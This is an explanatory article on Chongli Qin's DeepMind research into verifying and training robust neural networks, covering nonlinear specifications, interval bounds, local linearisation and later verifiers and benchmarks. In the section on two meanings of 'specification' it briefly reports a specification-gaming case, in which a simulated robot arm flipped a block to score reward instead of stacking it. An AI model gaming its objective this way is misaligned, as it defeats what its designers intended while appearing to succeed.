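# Chongli Qin's place in DeepMind's specification, robustness and verification research agenda

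## What did DeepMind's robustness group propose, and what was Qin's part in it?

Chongli Qin is a machine-learning researcher who, in 2018 and 2019, belonged to the Robust and Verified Deep Learning group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The group, led by Pushmeet Kohli, studied how to make neural networks reliable. A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights, often many millions of them, which an automatic procedure adjusts on training examples. Nobody can check those weights by reading them, as a programmer checks code, so the group looked for other ways to establish that a network does what it should. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a post by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, presented this programme to a general audience on 28 March 2019. The post was also titled "Towards Robust and Verified AI" (MacSurfer, *Google's DeepMind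 asks what it means for AI to fail*).

Engineers usually train a model on one set of examples and test it on another, which measures how well it performs on average. A model that does very well on this test can still fail badly on particular inputs. Kohli and colleagues gave the example of an image classifier that correctly labelled a photograph of a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel (about two steps on a 0–255 scale), too small for a person to notice, it labelled the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. A small change chosen to make a model give a wrong output is called an adversarial perturbation. Ordinary test images almost never contain one, so a high test score is little evidence that a model can withstand them.

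Programmers call a behaviour a bug when it departs from the specification, meaning what the program is supposed to do. The group carried the word over to learned models. A specification in this sense is a stated property that a model's inputs and outputs must satisfy, and one can write it as

F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every input x in a chosen set and its output y.

F measures how far the model breaks the property, so any positive value is a violation. For the sloth, the set contains every image that differs from the photograph by no more than a fixed amount per pixel, called the perturbation radius. F is the classifier's logit, or raw score, for "race car" minus its logit for "sloth". Quite different properties fit the same form. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) included the requirement that a model's output never fall when an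 input rises. A lender, for example, might require that an applicant's credit score never fall when their income rises.

One way to check whether a model meets a specification is falsification, which means searching for an input that violates it. A failed search doesn't prove that the model meets the specification, because a better search might have found a violation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For an image of an eight, a standard search of 200 steps, restarted from 10 random points, found no perturbation that changed the network's answer. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the permitted size that made the network classify the image as a two.

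The alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the specification holds for every input in the set, including untested ones. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it always determines whether the property is true, given enough time. In the worst case, complete verifiers enumerate an exponential number of cases, which makes them hard to use on large networks. Incomplete verifiers reduce the computation through a convex relaxation, which replaces the set of values a network can produce with a larger convex set over which the worst case is easy to compute. If the larger set contains no violation, the property is true. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the violation may involve values the network can't produce.

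Kohli and colleagues proposed three tasks for the field: testing efficiently whether models satisfy their specifications, training models to satisfy them, and proving that the models do.

### Searching for rare failures

Researchers had already learned to distrust weak tests of image classifiers. Many models that looked robust dropped to essentially 0% adversarial accuracy (the share of test examples still classified correctly under attack) when someone tried a stronger attack. The DeepMind group applied this lesson to reinforcement learning agents, which learn to earn reward by trial and error and whose mistakes can have serious consequences even when they happen only once.

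Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) began *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by noting that a tester who samples situations at random needs at least N attempts to be reasonably confident that an agent fails less than once in N. So if one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, a car maker has to drive at least 100 million miles to learn whether the car is worth deploying.

Their remedy was a second model that predicts, from the starting conditions alone, how likely the agent is to fail. But a good agent fails too rarely to provide many examples to learn from. After about 300,000 episodes of training, one of their agents, a simulated humanoid whose task was to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They therefore trained the predictor on existing records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell far more often. To search for a failure, the tester draws a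 batch of random starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

Uesato and colleagues compared this with random testing on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The table gives the expected amount of testing needed to find one failure, for the median of five agents in each domain.

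| | Random testing | Guided testing | Training the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes, 2.7 hours | 5 episodes, 1.1 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes, 77 hours | 33 episodes, 6 minutes | 70 minutes |

The median reduction in the number of episodes was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The reductions in clock time, including the time spent training the predictor, were 27-fold and 61-fold.

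The predictor also helps to estimate how often an agent fails. The tester oversamples dangerous starts and then scales each result down by the amount of oversampling. A poor predictor wastes episodes but doesn't bias the estimate, provided it never rates a possible failure as impossible. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random sampling needed 510,000. The researchers also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the tester had no basis for choosing among them. The guided method picked an agent more than three times as robust.

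The approach works only if the weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledged. The predictor could miss a wholly new kind of failure that an agent acquired late in training. Both domains were also simulators in which failures are easy to recognise, which is not always the case in real settings.

In a companion study, *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues took agents that navigate 3D mazes about as well as people do on average, and optimised the maze layout to make them fail. The agents sometimes failed completely to find the goal in mazes that looked surprisingly simple. Kohli and colleagues added that such mazes stayed hard for the agent even after many walls were removed, so complexity does not explain the failures. Agents with significantly different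 architectures also failed on the same mazes.

### Putting a box around every output

A search can miss violations, so it tends to make a model look more reliable than it is. For the second task, the group therefore trained models against a guaranteed bound on the worst case rather than against whatever an attack found. The main tool was interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer to produce a box that contains every possible output.

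A layer with two inputs is enough to show how it works. Let the original input be (0.5, 0.2) and the perturbation radius 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The layer computes

a = 2x₁ − x₂
b = x₁ + x₂ − 0.8

and then replaces any negative result with zero, a common step known as a ReLU. The smallest possible a combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. In the same way b runs from −0.3 to 0.1, and after the ReLU from 0 to 0.1.

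Suppose the specification is that b must never exceed a, so F = b − a. The largest b in the box is 0.1 and the smallest a is 0.5, so the worst case is F = 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. This is below zero, so a few additions have proved that the property holds for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs.

The bound is slightly loose, though, because b reaches 0.1 only when x₁ is 0.6, and a falls to 0.5 only when x₁ is 0.4. No single input produces both values, and the true worst case is −0.5. This slack makes the method incomplete. A specification requiring a to exceed b by at least 0.45 would be true, but the box would give a worst case of −0.4 + 0.45 = 0.05, and the proof would fail. In a deep network, the slack can build up from layer to layer.

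For a layer with weight matrix W and offsets c, intervals with midpoints m and half-widths r become intervals with midpoints Wm + c and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs dropped. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

The bound takes little enough compute to be used inside the training loop. For each training image, Gowal and colleagues computed the worst scores that the box allows, with the true label at its lower limit and every other label at its upper limit. They then penalised the network for errors on those scores as well as on its ordinary ones. Training was unstable when they used the full perturbation radius from the start, so they began with a radius of zero and raised it slowly. Training this way moves the network's weights towards values for which the crude box is fairly tight. The simple method improved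 on the best provable error rates then available on standard image benchmarks, although most specialists had expected to need more elaborate bounds.

The group also had a more refined method for the third task, proof. Dvijotham and colleagues treated verification as a search for the largest violation of the specification. They relaxed the equations linking each layer to the next into weighted penalty terms, so that any choice of weights gives a valid upper limit on that violation. An optimiser then adjusts these weights to lower the limit. A limit below zero proves the property, but a true property may go unproved if the limit stays too loose.

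### Two meanings of "specification"

DeepMind's safety researchers used the same word in a different sense. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), dated 27 September 2018, announced a first post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) described specification as defining the purpose of a system, robustness as designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring and controlling its activity.

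In that scheme, specification is about what the designers really want. According to Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems*, Ortega and Maini distinguished the ideal specification (the designers' wishes), the design specification (the blueprint they build from) and the revealed specification (how the system turns out to behave). Kohli's group mostly took the desired property as given and asked whether a model satisfies it. Krakovna classed verification and worst-case robustness under robustness, so most of the group's programme belongs there, even though it uses the word "specification". MacSurfer confused the two senses of the word and credited Ortega and Maini's distinction to Kohli and his co-authors.

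The difference matters because a proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, described a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A verifier could in principle correctly prove that the arm always raises that face to the required height, even though the blocks remain unstacked. The group knew about this problem. Uesato was an author of both posts, and Kohli and colleagues listed learning specifications from human feedback among the open problems, on the grounds that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely.

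### Qin's part

Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato and Sven Gowal wrote the 2019 post. Qin was not an author, but they list her in the closing note as one of the group's seven members, along with themselves, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. They cite her once in the body, as "Qin, 2018", where they describe extending verification to more sophisticated models and to specifications beyond adversarial robustness. She was joint first author of the cited paper.

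She was also the fifth of nine authors on the interval bound propagation paper by Gowal and colleagues, the post's main evidence that specification-consistent training works. She is not an author of the agent-testing paper, the maze study or the dual-method paper, so in the work described here she worked on training and proof rather than the search for failures in agents.

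## How did Qin extend proofs beyond resistance to small input changes?

In 2018, most neural-network verifiers could handle only linear specifications, in which F is a weighted sum of the network's outputs plus a constant. The sloth specification is linear because F is one logit minus another. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham et al., 2019) extended the proofs to properties that no such sum can express. Qin and Dvijotham contributed equally to the paper, which was a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

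Qin and colleagues were motivated by the fact that people rarely use a prediction on its own. In a self-driving car, the vision system passes its labels to a controller, so the labels matter because they affect how the car drives. It may be acceptable to mistake a dog for a cat, but not to mistake a tree for another car. A specification that only requires the correct label to score highest treats these errors as equally bad, so the team studied three specifications that are closer to what a user cares about.

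The first specification concerns the meaning of labels. Every pair of labels has a distance, which is zero between a label and itself. The softmax turns the network's logits into probabilities, and the specification limits the average distance from the true label, weighted by those probabilities. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. They took the distances from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. Two vehicles or two animals are at most 0.22 apart, while a vehicle and an animal are at least 0.26 apart. The researchers set the limit, ε, at 0.23.

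The pendulum specification comes from physics. A network receives the position and angular velocity of a swinging pendulum and predicts its state a tenth of a second later. Friction drains energy from a real pendulum, so the predicted state should never have more energy than the current one. For a pendulum of mass m and length l, at height h and with angular velocity ω, the energy is

E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

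where g is the acceleration due to gravity. F is the predicted energy minus the current energy, and the squared velocity makes it nonlinear.

The last specification is for a system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up, as an accounting program might. The specification limits the expected absolute error in the total. Two misreadings can cancel out (a 3 and a 5 read as two 4s still make 8), so the system may satisfy the specification while getting individual digits wrong. The main test used two digits and a limit of 1.

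### Enclosing the specification in a convex set

The method begins with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every value inside the network, which a technique such as interval bound propagation can supply. It then relaxes the activations, such as the ReLU, whose graph bends where its input x is zero. If x can be either negative or positive, the relaxed output can lie anywhere in the triangle where it is at least 0, at least x, and at most u(x − l)/(u − l). If x can't change sign, the ReLU is already linear over the range and needs no relaxation.

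Other researchers had already developed these steps, but they relaxed the network one neuron at a time, and each softmax output depends on all the logits. Qin and colleagues added a relaxation of the specification itself. Let z be the value of F. The possible combinations of input, output and z usually form a curved set that is hard to search, so the method encloses them in a larger convex set. Qin and colleagues call a specification "convex-relaxable" if an efficient procedure can construct such a set.

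A solver then looks for the largest z that satisfies all the constraints. Because the problem is convex, the solver can find the true maximum, while an ordinary attack may stop at a lower local maximum. As with any convex relaxation, a negative maximum proves the specification, but a positive one leaves open whether it holds.

For the label specification, some algebra removes the division in the softmax. The probability of label j is exp(yⱼ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. That sum is always positive, so multiplying through by it gives an equivalent condition:

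F = Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)(dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0,

where dⱼ is the distance from label j to the true label. Labels closer than ε make F smaller and more distant ones make it larger. The solver therefore needs a lower limit on the exponentials of close labels and an upper limit on those of distant ones. The exponential curve bends upwards, so it can serve as its own lower limit. (In practice, the researchers replaced it with tangent lines, which a faster kind of solver can handle.) The upper limit is the chord, the straight line joining the ends of the curve over the permitted range:

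exp(y) ≤ exp(l) + (y − l)(exp(u) − exp(l))/(u − l).

The following illustration is constructed and does not come from the paper. A classifier sees a photograph of a dog. The distances from "dog" are 0 for dog, 0.1 for cat and 1 for truck, and ε is 0.23. One number, t, describes the permitted change to the photograph and runs from 0 to 1. The logits are 1 + 4t for dog, 1 + 2t for cat and 2t for truck, so

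F = −0.23 exp(1 + 4t) − 0.13 exp(1 + 2t) + 0.77 exp(2t).

Suppose a verifier uses only the separate ranges of the logits: 1 to 5 for dog, 1 to 3 for cat and 0 to 2 for truck. It must allow for the case where the dog and cat logits are at their lowest and the truck logit is at its highest. This gives F = +4.71, so the proof fails. But no photograph produces that combination, because the dog logit is lowest at t = 0 and the truck logit is highest at t = 1.

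The convex program keeps the link through t. It leaves the dog and cat terms as they are and replaces exp(2t) with its chord, 1 + 6.39t. The largest value of F is then about −0.10, at t ≈ 0.12, which proves that the specification holds. The true worst case is −0.21, at t = 0, where the expected distance is just under 0.20. The remaining slack comes entirely from the chord, which lies above the curve except at its ends.

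For quadratic specifications such as the pendulum's, the method replaces each product of two variables with a new variable. Bounds on the two factors give linear bounds on their product, and a variable that stands for a square must lie between the square's curve and its chord. A further condition, positive semidefiniteness, makes the new variables behave together more like actual products. Enforcing it takes a lot of computation, and it helped only a little here. With it, the method verified 0.9% more test points at perturbation radii up to 0.02, and 4.8% more at larger radii.

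### How much the method could prove

Qin and colleagues couldn't define the set of all reasonable photographs or digits, so they checked every input within a given perturbation radius of each test example. The verification bound is the share of test examples for which the method proves the specification. The adversarial bound is the share for which an attack, restarted from 20 random points, finds no violation. The share that truly satisfies the specification lies between the two, so a small gap means that the method failed to prove the specification for few of the examples that satisfy it. A large gap is harder to interpret, because the attack may also have missed violations.

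For the pendulum, which has only three state variables, the researchers could replace the attack with a brute-force search over a grid of 239,000 points. The table gives the gaps from the main experiments.

| Specification | Perturbation radius | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Label distance, CIFAR-10 | up to 6/255 | under 0.9 |
| Sum of two digits | up to 2/255 | under 1.5 |
| Sum of two digits | 6/255 | about 13 |
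| Pendulum energy | 0.02 | 3.98 (70.00% proved, 73.98% by brute force) |
| Pendulum energy | 0.06 | 22.05 |

The convex method was about ten times faster on the pendulum than brute force, which checks a grid of states. Its advantage would grow with more state variables, because the grid has to cover every combination of their values.

The digit results are less secure than the table suggests. An appendix to the paper gives larger gaps for two digits, 4.2 points at a radius of 2/255 and 19.9 at 6/255. At 2/255, the gap was 14.1 points for three digits and 26.1 for four. Qin and colleagues suspected that products of probabilities caused these gaps, since calculating the expected error in a total involves multiplying the probabilities for one image by those for another. A fourth specification, which requires a digit classifier always to keep some uncertainty, also contains products. Its gap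 was 19.9 points at 2/255 and close to 44 at 6/255.

The proofs are tightest for the label specification, but that specification is easy to satisfy. With the paper's distances, a classifier that ignored the photograph and gave all ten labels equal probability would have an expected distance of between 0.19 and 0.225, depending on the true label. This is always below the limit of 0.23, so the classifier would pass on every image. A classifier that gave a photograph of a dog an 85% probability of being a truck and a 15% probability of being a dog would also pass, with an expected distance of about 0.22. The limit rules out confusing vehicles with animals only when the classifier is nearly certain of its answer. The small gap is good evidence that the method can prove the specification in most cases where it holds, but a high verification bound on this task is weak evidence that a classifier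 is good.

### Can a proof show which model is better?

More ambitiously, Qin and colleagues also hoped to show that when ordinary testing can't separate two models, the one with the higher verification bound is better at the task, which would make verification a way to diagnose hidden faults. They said their experiments demonstrated this for all three specifications, but they reported a pair of models for only two, with none for digit sums.

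The two pendulum models provide the better evidence. At a radius of 0.06, the method proved the energy specification for 64.16% of test states with model A and 34.53% with model B. The researchers then ran each model for 200 steps, using each prediction as the next input. Model A stayed close to the simulated pendulum and eventually came to rest, while model B kept swinging. Model B did worse over the long run even though it had the lower error on single-step predictions, the usual test (0.054 against 0.072).

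Loose bounds probably don't explain the ranking. The paper attributes its tightness figures to model A, but this can't be right for the pendulum. Adding the gap of 22.05 points to model A's 64.16% would mean that about 86% of neighbourhoods satisfied the specification at radius 0.06, compared with only 73.98% at 0.02. The share can't rise with the radius, because a larger neighbourhood contains all the violations of the smaller one. The figures fit model B, which the appendix uses for a similar comparison. If they are model B's, then model B satisfies the specification in about 57% of neighbourhoods, which is less than the 64.16% the method proved for model A.

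However, the researchers had trained model A to behave this way. Its training penalised errors in predicted energy and any rise in energy, while model B learned only to match the next state. The comparison is good evidence that training for a physical property can improve long-run predictions, but weaker evidence that discovering the difference requires a proof. Counting how often each model gained energy on ordinary test states might also have revealed it, but the paper does not report that check for these two models.

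A model that always predicted a pendulum hanging at rest would also satisfy the energy specification, because it would never add energy, but it would be useless as a simulator. Each proof covers only a single step from a state near a test point. Over 200 steps a model can drift into states that no proof covers, so the method did not guarantee the accurate run observed for model A.

For the CIFAR-10 pair, the method proved that the label specification held for 93.5% of images with model A and 84.3% with model B. To illustrate the difference, Qin and colleagues blended photographs of three vehicles and mapped the label each model gave every blend. Model A's labels were more consistent in meaning, while model B more readily labelled blends as animals. But most blends are far from any test photograph, and a few maps can't show that the pattern is general.

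The two classifiers were also trained differently, with more weight on robustness for model A. Model A was provably robust on 24.61% of test images at a radius of 8/255, and model B on 39.25% at 2/255. The difference in training could explain both model A's higher verification bound and its tidier maps. But the specification also accepts hedged answers, so some of model A's lead may come from less confident predictions, and comparing only two models isn't enough to separate these explanations.

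### Later verifiers for nonlinear properties

Two years later, five of Qin's co-authors returned to the softmax. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) studied specifications that involve probability, including those for networks with random weights. For a linear function of the softmax, it showed how to solve the final maximisation exactly instead of enclosing the exponentials between curves and chords. The number of cases grows as 3 to the power of the number of labels, but for ten labels a cluster of processors can work through them in milliseconds. On one digit classifier with random weights, the framework raised the share of images with a robustness proof from 60.2% to 74.6%. The proofs still depended heavily on the bounds for earlier layers, and solving the last step exactly could not make up for loose ones.

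Another drawback of Qin's approach is that someone must construct a suitable convex set for each new type of specification. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) instead treated the specification as extra operations at the end of the network. Their verifier, GenBaB, puts straight-line limits above and below each operation in both the network and the specification. If the resulting bound is too loose, GenBaB splits the range of one internal value in two and bounds each part separately. It keeps splitting until it has proved every part, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

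The dog illustration shows why this helps. Splitting the truck logit's range at 1 divides the problem at t = 0.5. Each half has its own shorter chord, which lies closer to the curve. The worst case is −0.21 in the first half and −3.49 in the second. This single split is enough to make the bound equal the true worst case.

The natural place to split a ReLU is at zero, where it bends, but a sine or a product has no such obvious point. GenBaB therefore calculates good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. It also estimates which internal value would improve the bound most if split. Shi and colleagues tested it on a small network built from sine functions, using 100 images left after removing the easy cases and those with known counterexamples. Without splitting, the verifier proved robustness for 4 of them. Basic splitting raised this to 9, better choices of which value to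 split raised it to 56, and the precomputed points raised it to 60.

The GenBaB evaluation also included a specification closer to Qin's. A network proposes an operating plan for a power grid, and the verifier checks whether the plan respects physical constraints that involve sines, squares and products. GenBaB proved 22 of the 23 cases, and an attack found a real violation in the other. Without splitting, the verifier proved only 16.

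This approach is now part of the leading general-purpose verifier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, placed first among 13 tools. The competition's specification format also gained nonlinear operations in 2026. Before that, the format had no trigonometric functions, so the designers of the power-grid test had to build the constraints into the network.

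When a system has few inputs, verifiers also no longer have to limit their proofs to inputs near test examples. In the competition's cersyve problems, they must prove properties of safety certificates for control systems. These certificates are networks meant to identify states from which the system can remain safe, and the proof must cover an entire bounded state space of two to six dimensions. A comparable proof for photographs would still require someone to define which possible images count as reasonable. That problem led Qin and colleagues to use neighbourhoods around test examples.

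*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also addresses repeated steps, but for a network that controls a physical system whose equations are known, whereas Qin's network had to learn the pendulum's motion. If a verifier puts a new box around the possible states after every step, it loses the information about which values can occur together, and the error accumulates, much as separate ranges for the dog and truck logits made the first proof in the illustration fail. The paper's verifier, CLIPPER, can instead carry linear bounds through the controller and the equations over many steps, and it splits the difficult parts as GenBaB does.

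In a standard set of 12 control problems, eight had specifications that held. CLIPPER proved six of these and also computed the reachable states for the four problems whose specifications were false. It could not prove the other two, a quadrotor problem and a spacecraft-docking problem, and neither could any competing tool that Akinwande and colleagues tested.

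## How did Qin's work change training and testing?

Qin's paper on nonlinear specifications was mainly about proving properties of a network after training. Her next first-author paper was about training networks to withstand attacks in practice, without proving that they would.

The usual way to get such a network is adversarial training, which trains it on the worst perturbed version of each image that a search can find. The search looks for changes that raise the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is (here, minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label). Each step computes the gradient, which is how steeply the loss rises as each pixel changes. It then moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any that have left the perturbation radius. Every step needs another backward pass through the network, so the computation needed for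 training grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

Adversarial training takes less computation if the attack uses fewer steps. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) tried this on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, then tested each network with a much stronger attack.

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
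| Ordinary accuracy | 84.4% | 83.7% | 87.7% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 0% | 0% | 45.9% | 46.0% | 46.1% |

Training with only one or two search steps had made adversarial perturbations harder to find without removing them. The loss had become so jagged around each image that the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the loss a short distance away, so a short search could miss them. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. It can also mislead testers, because a network with this fault looks robust under a weak attack.

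### Keeping the loss straight

Qin and her co-authors noticed that the loss was much closer to a straight line around each image when training used four or more steps, so they trained for straightness directly.

Let ℓ(x) be the loss on an image x, and δ a perturbation. If the loss were perfectly straight near x, the gradient ∇ℓ(x) would predict its change exactly, as δᵀ∇ℓ(x). (This multiplies each pixel's change by the slope for that pixel and adds up the results.) The measure γ is the largest error in this prediction over all permitted perturbations:

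γ = max |ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, γ was around 10 for the networks trained with one or two steps and around 0.1 for the others.

A small γ matters because it limits how much damage a perturbation can do:

|ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

The proof takes one line. The change in the loss equals the predicted change plus the prediction error, and the error is never larger than γ.

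Suppose the loss on an image is 0.2, the gradient predicts a rise of at most 0.3, and γ is 0.1. No permitted perturbation can then raise the loss above 0.6. At that loss, the correct label still has a probability of about 55%, so it remains the model's top prediction.

If γ were exact, this argument would prove that the network is robust. But the method estimates γ by searching for the perturbation where the straight line fits worst, and the search can miss it, so the trained network isn't guaranteed to be robust. If the true γ in the illustration were 0.5, the bound would allow a loss of up to 1.0. At that loss, the correct label would have a probability of only 37%, and another label could have a higher one.

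For each training image, the method minimises

ℓ(x) + λγ + μ|δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation found by the search, and λ and μ set the weight of the two penalties. The last term discourages steep slopes, since a loss can be perfectly straight and still rise quickly. It penalises the slope only in the direction of δ*, whereas the bound involves every direction, which is another reason to treat the objective as a guide to training rather than a certificate.

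### What the method gained

The largest gains came on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table compares the method with adversarial training on the same type of network.

| Perturbation radius | Training method | Search steps | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255 | Local linearisation | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
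| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | Local linearisation | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

Training at 4/255 took 7 hours on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues tested the ImageNet models on only 1,000 images, but the 7.3-point lead is too large to be sampling noise. They also left out their strongest attack, which tries each wrong label in turn and could have taken several days on 50 graphics processors.

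The γ penalty accounts for most of the time saved, and the slope penalty for most of the gain in accuracy. With the γ penalty alone, training reached 41.3% accuracy using two search steps, slightly better than adversarial training did with 30. Adding the slope penalty raised accuracy to 47.0%.

At a radius of 16/255, the method brought no improvement and greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. The researchers suspected that this radius was too large. In one photograph of a bobsled, the attack erased the kerb beside the track and added faint images to the white background, changes that a person would notice.

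On CIFAR-10, the best model reached 52.81% at 8/255. This matched the state of the art, since a published model from a rival method, TRADES, scored 52.58% under the same attack. Training was not especially fast, because it used 15 search steps. With two steps and γ alone, a smaller network reached 44.5%, compared with 0% for adversarial training with two steps.

The CIFAR-10 ranking also depended on the attack used for testing. Under an attack that targets whichever wrong label currently scores highest, adversarial training was slightly more accurate than Qin's model, at 55.26% against 54.95%. The attack that targets every wrong label separately reversed the order, reducing adversarial training to 49.79% and Qin's model to 52.81%. For each image, it used 20 random starts for each of nine wrong labels and 200 steps from each start, or up to 36,000 steps.

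### How the results held up

Croce and Hein (2020) built a standard test called AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. One of the four, Square Attack, changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It doesn't use gradients, so a jagged loss can't interfere with it in the usual way.

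Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models. It lowered the reported accuracy of 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. Only Qin's CIFAR-10 model scored higher than reported, at 52.84% compared with 52.81% in her paper. Her team's own test had been slightly harsher than AutoAttack, the new standard, but used much more computation.

The results of the individual attacks also suggest that the model's gradients were reliable for finding attacks. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left the model with 60.01% accuracy, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it to 52.85%. This order can be reversed when a model's gradients are obfuscated. One network in the same study kept 79.28% accuracy under a gradient-based attack but only 20.44% under Square Attack. Croce and Hein did not retest Qin's ImageNet model, so its 47.0% accuracy has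 weaker support.

Li and Yu (2022) used straightness to speed up adversarial training further in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*. They penalised the same prediction error but took only one search step. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained with plain one-step training had 78.4% accuracy against the simple attack used in training but 0% under AutoAttack. Their method reached 45.8% under AutoAttack, close to the 46.4% of a ten-step method that needed about 30 times as much training time.

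Qin's CIFAR-10 result has long been surpassed. In April 2026, her model ranked 69th of 98 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The top model scored 73.71%, using a much larger network and 300 million additional synthetic images. The best model listed without extra images scored 58.09%, about five points above Qin's, so most of the progress has come with more data. The leaderboard has also slowed down. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of the ordinary accuracy that robust models lose, dates all 98 entries to between 2018 and 2024.

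Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. One model on the leaderboard scores 71.28% under the standard test but 64.20% when testers also try adversarial images made for the network it was built from. Researchers also disagree about whether perturbations of 8/255 on small images are a suitable test. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that such perturbations are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors almost always detect them, and that they are even easier to detect in larger images. Qin's team had raised a similar doubt about perturbations of 16/255 on ImageNet.

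### The price of a proof

Interval bound propagation, the method behind the group's earlier robust training, does not rely on a search that can fail when the loss is jagged. It is also faster than adversarial training. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven search steps and 1.5 seconds for ordinary training.

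On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification fell to 8.05%, from a previous best of 19.32%. These figures are for a perturbation radius of 0.3, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The network still misclassified only 1.66% of unperturbed digits.

Photographs were much harder. The table compares three ways of training on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The networks and attacks differ, so small differences in the results would mean little, but the differences here are large.

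| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Gowal and colleagues) | 83.34% | 0% | 0% |
| Interval bounds (Gowal and colleagues) | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% |
| Local linearisation (Qin and colleagues) | 86.28% | 52.84% | No proof |

The network trained with interval bounds got about half of the ordinary photographs wrong, but it could be proved robust on almost every image that withstood the attack. Replacing the bounds with an exact solver, which had ten minutes per image, raised verified accuracy by less than half a point, so the crudeness of the bounds was no longer the main obstacle. The loss of accuracy came from training the network to suit them. A later provable model on the RobustBench leaderboard shows much the same pattern, with 44.73% ordinary accuracy and 32.24% verified accuracy.

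Gowal and colleagues also trained what they described as the first provably robust ImageNet model, using images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and a perturbation radius of only 1/255. They proved that the model would classify 6.13% of the images correctly under any perturbation within that radius, compared with 0.1% for a classifier that always gave the same answer. The model's accuracy on unperturbed images was 15.96%, against 51.16% with ordinary training.

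The local linearisation model is better for a system that must be right most of the time. The interval-trained model is preferable only where a user needs certainty about particular inputs and can reject the rest. Even that certainty is limited, because verified accuracy is measured on test images whose correct labels are already known. For a new photograph, a proof can show only that small changes won't alter the network's answer, which may already be wrong.

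### Changes that should not matter

In all of this work, a perturbation was a small change to each pixel. But many changes that a classifier should ignore, such as different lighting or make-up, alter the pixels a lot. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) extended adversarial training to such changes. Qin was joint first author.

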